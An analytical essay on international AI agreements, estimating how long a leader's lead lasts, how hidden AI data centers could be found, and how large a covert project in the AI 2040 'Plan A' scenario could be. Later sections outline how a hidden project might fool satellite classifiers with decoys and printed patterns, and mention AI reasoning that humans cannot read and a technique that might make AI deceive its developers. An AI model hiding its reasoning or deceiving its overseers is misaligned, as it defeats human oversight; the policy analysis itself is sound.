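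The weakest step is the estimate of how much the lead would grow. Extending it from several months to 12 or 24 would at least double it, and that follows only if smuggling and distillation are the main reasons the lead is short, since publication and the movement of skilled staff would continue. GLM-5.3 appeared three months after the essay, which is equally consistent with Anthropic's second scenario and with a skeptic's view that methods spread whatever governments do.

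Anthropic's claim about safety is also open to question. The company thinks a close race makes developers careless and a long lead makes China more willing to talk. But in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American side rejects a pause because it is winning. In Stafford and Trager's model, a bargain holds because the laggard stays close enough to punish the leader for cheating.

A lead of 12 to 24 months would help defenders a good deal, since it would cover four to eight 90-day disclosure periods. It could still be too short, because Anthropic estimates that the defensive work might take years.

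### Open rivals and hidden ones

Unlike a secret project, Z.ai can hire and sell openly, so a secret project that had to rely on its own work would probably fall behind faster than the measured gaps suggest.

But a secret project can download GLM-5.3 too. As long as companies publish strong models, a leader's advantage over a secret project can't be much longer than its advantage over the best open model, which is three to seven months on most of these measures. If an agreement banned further releases, existing copies would remain, so a secret project would start from the best model published before the ban.

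From there, the secret project's progress would depend on its chips and on what it could still copy. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, a seven-month lead in methods multiplies efficiency by about 2.2, far less than the 270-fold hardware advantage a large national project would have over a hidden cluster. That hardware gap would keep a secret project from winning a race, but the project could still use what it had downloaded, and last spring's hacking skill is enough to break into a computer whose owner is late with an update.

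## Finding hidden data centers, and what better AI would add

A leader would have to find such a project before it could act against it. The best public evidence about how hard that would be comes from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of large AI data centers. Epoch uses only sources that anyone can read or buy, so an intelligence agency should be able to do at least as well.

### How the public search works

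A search usually begins with a tip. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's researchers learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. The New York Times, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

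Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the building has cooling units with fans on its roof or around it. It also has a row of backup generators, usually diesel, beside it, and a substation that connects it to the grid. In the United States, companies normally need an air quality permit to run the generators. The permit shows how many there are and how powerful they are, and the application often names the owner.

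The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power a site uses. At a Google data center in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit listed a nearly identical figure. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but an estimate can be far off if they misidentify the equipment. They once mistook another kind of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They estimate a site's computing capacity from its power and the likely type of chip.

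The method works in China too. Based partly on satellite images and company disclosures, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computers.

When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 15 percent figure in July 2026. By late November 2026 the database had grown to 96 sites, and on December 3 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. In about a year, a small research group had roughly tripled the share of the world's AI compute it tracked, even as the total grew quickly.

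That is encouraging, but the search didn't involve anyone trying to hide a data center. Most of the missing sites are probably just small, foreign or old, since Epoch AI concentrates on large American ones that opened in 2024 or later. A secret project also wouldn't issue a press release about its data center.

Satellite images are much better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two checks of known sites. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center, which had permits for 15. According to the report, even the largest data centers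 may look too generic to identify without a known location.

### Following the chips

Sales records are another way to find hidden data centers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the group combines chipmakers' financial statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out who bought the world's AI chips. This is easier because the market is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute.

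By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to Chinese buyers as a group and the rest to smaller cloud companies, national projects, laboratories and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that most of these could be traced with more work, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

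The limit is soft, though, because Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately and a company may keep the chips it owns anywhere. A government could also take chips from a company whose purchases are well documented. For comparison, *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the share of compute diverted to covert projects.

Records can reveal a lot even where the government is secretive, because a project that needs suppliers, builders and electricians has many chances to appear in someone's records. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), from the intelligence company Strider, identified 856 organizations involved in China's data center construction.

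### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well each method works as the hidden site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW but fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers beside a building that small are unusual. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. A site a tenth of that size doesn't need cooling towers.

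| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What an analyst could confuse it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | An estimated 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines, factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Thousands of data centers and many mid-size businesses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-meter container | Millions of businesses |

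They conclude that most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected if their owners don't try to hide them. This figure comes from a single test with public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But owners who do try to hide a site can generate their own electricity, disconnect the training network from the internet and dampen the vibrations that ground sensors pick up. They therefore warn about hidden clusters of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one that large would be difficult to conceal.

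Inspectors can observe a site's power use and heat, but the danger depends on its computing capacity, so the threshold also shifts with the efficiency of the chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, needs about 0.85. A 10 MW site would therefore hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents with Horinger's mix of chips and about 11,800 with Colossus 2's. Each generation of more efficient chips lets a cheater hide more compute behind the same cooling equipment.

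Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known sites or of chip production does. Inspectors at a monitored site know where the chips are and can cut the power as a last resort. New chips depend on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could watch these companies or shut down production. If a hidden project needed fewer chips, the theft of a few in transit would matter more, but neither form of monitoring would collapse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though some would need heavy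 investment.

Hidden chips are different, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are many more ordinary buildings to check. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and better algorithms halve the requirement every six months. The requirement would fall to 10,000 after 20 months and to 1,000 after 40. If AI research shortened the halving time to two months, the drop to 1,000 would take about 13 months. A leader's own discoveries would contribute to the decline as they spread.

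Some proposals would already require inspectors to detect more than they can. The bans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare apply to training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and one MIRI proposal would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses another gap, that a developer could train a model across many small clusters. But if the regime tracks every new chip, inspectors need to find only the chips that owners hid before it began.

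### What a leader's AI could add

The evidence is strongest for image analysis. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that detects data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. However, the test used labeled images, and scanning a whole country is harder. The Federation of American Scientists still describes automatic detection of data centers as mostly conceptual, because it would need a lot of training data and data centers are hard to tell from other industrial buildings.

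Better AI would let a leader examine every building in every new image, which no team of analysts could do. But it can't extract information that the image doesn't contain. If the chillers on a hidden site are the same model as those on a hospital, they will look the same to any analyst, human or AI. New sensors might help more. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. AI might speed up the invention of such sensors, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI describes a world in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, but only as a thought experiment.

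AI already helps modestly with searching records. Epoch AI's researchers often use it to find and search local permit databases. A leader with access to customs forms, bank transfers, electricity bills and job advertisements could have its AI compare them, which might expose a shell company that buys transformers for an empty warehouse. The ideas in *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), published by the CIA, depend on substantial future advances in AI's ability to combine data in this way. It is reasonable to expect AI to help like this, but there is little public evidence for it so far, and it would depend on getting the records. A government that runs its own secret project can leave that project out of the files it shares with inspectors.

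Intercepting communications is more promising when the targets are the people around a project rather than the project itself. A training cluster's most distinctive traffic passes between its own chips, where outsiders can't intercept it, but contractors, suppliers and relatives use ordinary phones and email. A leading project could plausibly use models like Mythos to hack into the computers of a construction company or a power utility, although nobody has published a test of AI on that task.

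Better AI might also let the leader read messages that a secret project believes are safe, if it finds weaknesses in codes before others do. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies' AI found weaknesses in some codes. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings, which they consider no immediate threat to the public. This use of AI against secret projects is conjecture, and the advantage might not last, because other researchers could find the same weaknesses and a careful project could keep its secrets off networks altogether.

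The CIA journal article *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but will also flood intelligence services with noise and disinformation. It concludes that human sources will become more important.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and lie detection

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects. Its model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A scientist in a closed country might value asylum for their family more than money. Other suggestions include interviews with researchers, international search warrants, and fake recruiters who offer scientists illegal work.

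Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each insider independently had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92 percent with 500 insiders and 22 percent with 50. The 0.5 percent figure is invented, and a government would choose loyal staff, but having more insiders would still make a report more likely.

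AI makes a secret project harder for the leader to find. Whoever runs the project can replace many of its researchers with AI systems, leaving fewer people who might defect and take their families abroad. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI will be doing a substantial share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force.

Lie detection is the most speculative of these uses. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the polygraph is reliable for screening. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends funding research into a better test, and Baker and colleagues say only that improved technology might help and that governments could abuse it. Using AI to compare hundreds of interviews for contradictions seems more feasible, because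 it would not need to read anyone's face or pulse.

### False alarms

A search that covers a whole country has to find a few targets among a very large number of innocent buildings. Suppose a country has 5 million commercial buildings and 150,000 of them have central chillers, which matches the American rate of about 3 percent. Five of those 150,000 hide AI clusters of about 1,000 H100-equivalents. An AI system examines all 150,000 and flags 90 percent of the hidden sites, but it also flags 1 percent of the innocent buildings.

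The system would catch at least four of the five hidden sites. It would also flag about 1,500 other buildings, so only one alarm in 334 would be correct. Inspectors making 100 surprise visits a year would need 15 years to check every flagged building. Larger sites are much easier to find because fewer buildings, perhaps 2,000, could be confused with them.

| Candidate buildings | Innocent buildings flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
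|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 1% | 1,500 | 0.3% |
| 150,000 | 0.1% | 150 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 69% |

A leader's AI could help most by reducing false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would shorten the inspectors' work from 15 years to about 18 months, even if the AI found no additional sites. Combining different kinds of evidence would also reduce false alarms, provided the evidence is independent. If electricity records cleared 95 percent of the 1,500 innocent buildings and kept 90 percent of the real sites, 75 false alarms would remain alongside about four real sites. But a cheat with its own generators would pass the electricity check, so the check would remove its real sites from the list along with the innocent buildings.

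Neither a building's owner nor the host government will welcome inspectors. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons, lets members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. Governments unwilling to make one such accusation are unlikely to make 150, and each false accusation makes the next harder to believe, as the United States learned after its claims about weapons in Iraq.

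### When speed outruns checking

A false alarm can kill people if the leader responds with sabotage or an air strike. The American military has already used AI to choose targets much faster than before. According to a November 2026 Newsweek article, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and select targets, contributed to more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026.

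One strike during the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children, and it is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake. Press accounts citing American officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, warnings that commanders ignored, and too much trust in AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

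If an analyst needed half an hour to confirm each target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 analysts working for 24 hours. A military could staff that. But if confirming a target meant ordering a new satellite image or contacting someone on the ground, each one might take days. The military would then have to choose between waiting and striking on the information it had, which could be old even if AI had produced the target list quickly.

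A leader hunting for data centers would usually have more time than an army on the first day of a war, because a building with suspicious cooling equipment will still be there next week. The leader would face time pressure again if it believed that a hidden project was weeks from building a dangerous system.

### A hidden project with AI of its own

The hidden project can use AI too, and it doesn't need the best models. It could run a published image classifier on pictures of its own site and adjust the roof until the classifier labeled it a supermarket. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses threats to AI that analyzes satellite images. One technique in this field is to cover an object with a printed pattern that keeps detection software from recognizing it from the air. AI could also write plausible invoices and years of email for a fake company, or create hundreds of decoys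 so that inspectors waste their visits.

The secret project also has an advantage, because it has to hide only a few sites while the leader has to consider every building. But it doesn't know which sensors and sources the leader has, just as the Soviet Union didn't in 1949, and a disguise that fools one classifier may trigger another.

Some evidence is hard to fake, however skilled the builders are. A site that draws 10 MW has to release about 10 MW of heat, whatever the building looks like. Construction is also more visible than operation, because land clearing, foundations and steel frames all appear in satellite images, and foundations can show where the rows of computers will go. The companies that sell these images keep archives. If the sanctioned project's AI improves after an agreement begins, it can search again through images taken years earlier, which a secret project can no longer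 change. The archives would help less in finding a cluster inside an old factory that already needed cooling towers for its furnaces.

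## The secret project in the AI 2040 scenario

A cluster that inspectors miss may still be too small to matter. The most detailed attempt to work out how small it would have to be accompanies Plan A, the agreement that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. The scenario assumes that the American government has unusually good judgment and tries to predict how everyone else would behave, including a China that signs the agreement and cheats. The AI Futures Project estimated how large a secret Chinese project could be and how likely it would be to succeed, but members of its team had different intuitions about these numbers and remain very uncertain.

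### What the two governments would agree

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the scenario assumes that people can't prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but can slow its development until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China make their agreement in 2029, about a year before AI could replace all of a leading company's programmers. Without the agreement, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030.

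In Astral Codex Ten's description, the governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, while auditors from both countries watch. The governments then trace existing chips with the help of sales records and the large size of most AI data centers. They move the chips to licensed sites that the other side may inspect. The monitoring equipment for those sites would take a year or two to get ready.

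Frontier training stops for about six months, then resumes under a shared ceiling on AI capability, which both governments raise at the same rate. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s the ceiling reaches top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts in essentially every field. It stays there while these systems work on making more powerful AI safe, and superintelligence follows in 2040. If the agreement collapsed before then, each side could destroy the other's data centers.

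Plan A calls for building a great many data centers and having regulators hold back new methods, because a secret project can copy a method but not a chip.

### How large the hidden project could be

The main estimate assumes that China makes a competent effort to divert chips, starting one year before the agreement, and that the United States makes a competent effort to track them. China could then keep about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The 80 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent. Several other figures in circulation look inconsistent because they come from different sources and measure different things.

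| Figure | Whose it is | H100-equivalents, if the world has 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent (0.1 to 1.4) | The AI Futures Project's median and interval | 1 million (200,000 to 2.8 million) |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | The same median, as a reader quoted it | 1.5 million |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | One author, describing a branch of the scenario | 500,000 |
| About 1 percent | Kokotajlo, in an interview | 2 million |
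| 1.5 percent | Astral Codex Ten | 3 million |

The reader's figure comes from the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, where one of the authors added that it does not yet account for detection. It equals 0.5 percent of 300 million H100-equivalents. In the branch with the smaller project, the world has 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If that stock doubled every nine months, it would reach 300 million in a little over five months, so both totals could describe the same year. The branch's secret project has 0.25 percent of the world's computing power, half the median but well inside the interval.

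Kokotajlo's figure comes from an interview, summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in which he expected governments to get about 99 percent of computing power into declared data centers. Astral Codex Ten's 1.5 percent is three times the median and slightly above the top of the interval, so it is closer to a worst case than to a best guess. The essay also applies it first to all existing chips and then to China's chips, which makes a large difference. If China held a tenth of the world's AI computing power, roughly its share since 2022, then 1.5 percent of its chips would be 0.15 percent of the world's, and the median of 0.5 percent of the world's computing power would be 5 percent of China's.

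The AI Futures Project also estimates that the secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that each leading company had before the agreement. If the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, each of those companies would have had about 15 million. The ratio is larger for the whole sanctioned side. In the branch, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which is 200 times what the secret project has.

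All of these estimates depend on governments tracking chips better than anyone does now. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million chips, 5 percent of their total, to remain unaccounted for. That share is over three times the top of Plan A's interval, although governments could demand records that researchers never see. Chips that American rules forbid are also still reaching China. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traces them through university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia, and examines the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer. A government that set aside such chips for three years before the agreement, instead of one, would start its secret project with more of them.

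The hidden project would also need power for its chips. At the 2026 rate of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, a project with 500,000 would need 500 megawatts, three times as much as Huawei's data center at Horinger. Its owners could split it into 50 sites of 10 megawatts, each near the smallest size that public methods can detect. But if each site had an independent 2 percent chance of exposure in a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one came to light would be 64 percent. Splitting the project would also slow the training of its models. By 2029, more efficient chips would reduce the power needed.

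### The odds the writers give

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project has about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert-dominating AI, undetected, before 2040. It gives about a 20 percent chance that a secret project overtakes the projects under the agreement or is on course to do so. To win, a secret project has to stay hidden and progress fast enough, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent in the scenario. It concludes that a government would not find the attempt worthwhile.

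The 10 percent could come from different beliefs. A project with a 40 percent chance of staying hidden until 2040 would need a 25 percent chance of fast enough progress, while one with a 20 percent chance of staying hidden would need a 50 percent chance. Someone who trusts the intelligence agencies to find a secret project but doubts that the sanctioned project's lead is large enough can therefore arrive at the same number as someone who believes the opposite.

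A reader objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China might gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project never won. But signing alone would slow America. The secret project would add only a small chance of victory and the risk of exposure, so the objection is a reason to doubt that China's signature means much. China also has a reason to sign honestly, because it is behind and the agreement would give it an enforced tie.

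Both governments could cheat by running secret projects. If each project had an independent 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert-dominating AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19 percent. Some of Plan A's critics think neither government would try, because governments frightened enough to sign would also be afraid to build such an AI. Another commenter replied that frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling, and that each could still gain power by secretly exceeding it.

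In terms of relative harm, a secret project that reached the ceiling would still be far from winning, because the sanctioned side would have AI of the same quality and could run about 200 times as many copies. Absolute harm depends on levels of ability that may come much earlier. Helping someone make a pathogen requires expertise in one field, while top-expert-dominating AI has to match the best experts in nearly all fields. A secret project's chance of building AI that can help make a pathogen before 2040 must therefore be higher than 10 percent, but the scenario's odds aren't enough to work out how much higher.

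### If every new method leaked

A hidden project's position depends on its effective computing power, which is the number of its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose it starts with K times less computing power than a leading company had in 2029. Methods improve by a factor of g each year, and a share f of that improvement leaks to the project. It then reaches the company's 2029 level after

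t = ln K / (f × ln g) years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If all of those gains leaked, a 30-fold handicap would disappear in 1.9 years and a 200-fold one in about 3. At the roughly threefold annual rate used in a RAND report, that would take 3.1 and 4.8 years. At either rate, the lead in chips would not last from 2029 to 2040.

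"Disappear" here means that the project could do what the leaders could do in 2029. The sanctioned side would have the same methods by then and at least as many chips, so it would still be 30 or 200 times ahead in effective computing power. That protects against a military rival, provided the sanctioned side is free to use its advantage. Plan A limits that freedom by requiring the sanctioned side to stop at the ceiling. Its AI would get no more capable from the mid-2030s, while a secret project could continue past the ceiling.

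Recent evidence suggests that chips are less decisive than the plan assumes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate for a national project implies that 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform that many operations in about 90 days. Public methods can reliably find a cluster of that size only if nobody is hiding it. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform as many operations in two days.

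Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, since a company with more chips can try more ideas. A secret project would be short of chips for experiments. But if the companies that ran the experiments published the results, the secret project would need only enough chips to use the results.

### Who would see the methods

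Plan A nevertheless calls for the companies to publish. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares several regimes and roughly estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

AI 2040 favors total research transparency, under which nearly all code, experiments and training runs would be open to the public immediately. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centers and test the newest models there, but the models' weights and much of the training data would stay inside. To keep thieves from copying the weights, the governments would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, auction the bandwidth, and publish everything that left. At that speed, copying a five-terabyte model would take about two months if a thief had the whole channel, and about 16 years if the thief could disguise stolen data as 1 percent of the traffic.

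Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded boundary with auditors from both countries, who would publish edited reports. The researchers could go home, and AI 2040 predicts that most leaks would come from what they remember. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would live on site and could send nothing out. Such secrecy is hard to maintain because, as the RAND report points out, a method also exists in conversations, documents and people's heads, and a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass it on.

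The estimated leaks are 67, 47 and 14 percent. Even with total transparency, the leak is well below 100 percent, because some progress consists of better datasets, which would stay inside the data centers. The table applies the formula above to each estimate. Its last column assumes that regulators have halved the pace, so methods improve about 2.4-fold a year.

| Share of progress that leaks | 30-fold gap, sixfold progress a year | 200-fold gap, sixfold progress a year | 30-fold gap, half the pace |
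|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.9 years | 3.0 years | 3.8 years |
| 67 percent (total transparency) | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 47 percent (filtered transparency) | 4.0 years | 6.3 years | 8.1 years |
| 14 percent (algorithmic security) | 13.6 years | 21 years | 27 years |

AI 2040 recommends making AI research public, which is the regime that helps a secret project most. It accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a greater worry than secret projects. At present, the only experts who know the latest systems well enough to advise a regulator work for the companies it regulates. If the research were public, outsiders could check a company's argument that its system is safe. They could also search the logs of declared data centers for illegal training runs, and a cheat would find it harder to predict what thousands of strangers might look for than to fool a few busy auditors.

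Transparency might also slow the search for better methods, since a company that has to share every discovery gains little by making one. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, a podcast host argued to Romeo Dean, who co-wrote it, that openness might attract more researchers because they like to publish. Dean found this persuasive and agreed that regulation has to provide most of the slowdown. Another commenter noted that a published technique might also improve the open-weight models that a secret project could already have downloaded.

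Keeping methods secret would cause other problems. One critic of the scenario wants officials from each country inside the other's laboratories, with heavy penalties for passing on what they learn. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know any unusually efficient method, and that they are the ones best able to build a hidden data center and use it there. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, though sympathetic to openness, warns that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. That loss matters less to Plan A, which relies on a supervised industry's lead over a hidden project, than to anyone who wants America to be the enforcer.

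### How much regulators would have to slow progress

With two-thirds of progress leaking, the 30-fold handicap would last the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 only if methods improved by no more than about 1.6-fold a year, roughly a quarter of the pace Ho and colleagues estimated. For the 200-fold handicap, the limit would be about twofold a year, or 40 percent of that pace.

A critic in the discussion of the scenario doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and gave a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and the Indian regulator approves it. Some academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter. The responsible American agency has 200 people, who are also handling complaints about bias and about a data center that harms fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian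 counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique. A month later, one test suggests that the technique may make AI more inclined to deceive its developers. The president would then have to threaten other countries over the result of a test few people understand.

The critic admits that good AI assistants might make the agency more effective, but does not expect them to fix its dysfunction. The story is invented, and drug regulators do hold back products for years. But a drug company must ask permission before selling anything, while a new training method can look like a routine adjustment. The critic would rather have governments dismantle chip factories, which are easier to see.

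The formula is too pessimistic about Plan A in one way. Closing the 30-fold gap would only bring the secret project to where the leaders were in 2029, a year before they replaced their own programmers. If top-expert-dominating AI took another 100-fold increase in effective computing power, an illustrative guess, the project would have to make up a factor of 3,000. With two-thirds of progress leaking, that would take 6.7 years at the current pace, until 2036, or 13 years at half the pace, until 2042. Whether the project beat the 2040 deadline would therefore depend on how well the regulators did their job. The longer period roughly matches Astral Codex Ten's report that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

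It is too optimistic in other ways, because the project would make discoveries of its own. Another reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid. Regulators could not slow research they didn't know about. On Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips, a project with 1/200 of the sanctioned side's research chips would work at about 1/14 of the sanctioned side's unregulated pace. That would improve the project's methods by about 13 percent a year. If nothing it found duplicated a leak, the 13 years would shorten to 11, ending in 2040. As the project's AI improved, the AI could also speed up the research by taking over more of it.

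The scenario's starting date is another assumption. One of its authors thinks secret projects look manageable if the agreement starts a year before AI can replace a company's programmers, and much more worrying if it starts at that point or later. If AI replaces human AI researchers during 2027, as the same group now expects, an agreement in 2029 would come too late, and the handicap would apply to a secret project that already had very capable AI.

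When a commenter suggested that a long pause would use up the whole lead, an author replied that it would not, because lie detectors and new ways of checking AI systems would make governments very confident by 2040 that no secret project existed. That answer relies on detection, which the lead was supposed to make less important. Plan A's lead in chips would at best allow roughly a decade to improve detection, and reliable lie detectors are still speculative.

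### The safety tax

The sanctioned side would also use part of its lead to improve safety. The clearest example is keeping the "chain of thought" readable. This is the written reasoning that many AI systems produce before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of deception. An AI that reasoned in a form no human could read might be more capable, so each company has a reason to develop one before its rivals do. Total transparency would reduce that temptation, since rivals would see the work and share the benefit. It would also let each government check that the other's companies were giving up this possible gain in capability for the sake of safety.

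With a large enough lead in chips, the sanctioned project can use safe methods that need more computing power and still stay ahead. If safe methods needed ten times as much computing power for the same result, a sanctioned side with 200 times the secret project's research chips would still have an effective lead of 20 times. If they needed 200 times as much, the lead would be gone. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the safer replacement model slowed research by a factor of only about 3.5.

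The secret project could use any methods that regulators had forbidden as too opaque, and it could learn from the public debate over each ban which ones were worth trying. The bans therefore reduce only the danger from the sanctioned side's own AI, and they widen the difference in caution between the two sides.

### Whether anyone would act on the evidence

The AI Futures Project's 0.5 percent is the share China could hide "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". A project of that size might still leave a lot of ambiguous evidence, such as a missing shipment, an unexplained power line or an engineer who stops publishing. Its survival would then depend on how officials interpreted that evidence.

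American analysts faced this problem with the Bitterfeld calcium and kept their low estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. Plan A would give officials a similarly low estimate, a median of 0.5 percent from respected forecasters. An analyst who found evidence of 3 percent might well look first for a mistake in that evidence.

In the scenario, governments would also risk more by acting on the evidence as the agreement succeeded. The American government pays every citizen a dividend from AI-driven growth, and the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Few presidents would risk that over a suspicious warehouse. Openness would help less than with declared data centers, because a secret site has no public logs. The accuser would have to rely on intelligence it might not want to reveal, and the accused government would deny the accusation.

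Delay does less damage when a hidden project is slow. The Soviet Union tested its bomb two years and eight months after the first calcium report. If regulators had halved the pace of progress and two-thirds of that progress leaked, a 30-fold handicap would last 5.7 years, and waiting 32 months to act would use up almost half of that time. At the current pace, the handicap would last 2.8 years, and the same wait would use up nearly all of it.

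## The objection that stockpiled computing power would undo the lead

Plan A's main protection against secret projects is a stock of chips too large for them to match. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought argues that this stock would become dangerous if the agreement failed. He compares the plan to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then uses dry tinder to build huge structures for studying the fire. The extra chips do no harm while everyone obeys the limits. Once someone stops obeying, the chips make a software intelligence explosion much faster than it would have been without an agreement. The danger comes mainly from a government or company inside the agreement, with a large share of the approved chips, rather than from an outsider with smuggled ones.

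### How much faster a breakout would be

Plan A restrains software from about 2030 but lets the world's computing power keep growing, about fivefold a year at first and roughly 1.6-fold a year from 2034. Davidson calculates that the total would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The two tenfold increases by 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and the four by 2040 would make it about 625 times faster (5⁴), which Davidson rounds to 600.

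An explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's chips would therefore take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Leads shrink in the same proportion. A defector that would have needed two years to catch up using 2030's chips would need 29 days in 2033 and 28 hours in 2040, if the other projects stayed at the agreed ceiling. Under Plan A, the defector would probably not be behind at all, because companies publish their methods and dozens of them catch up with the leaders.

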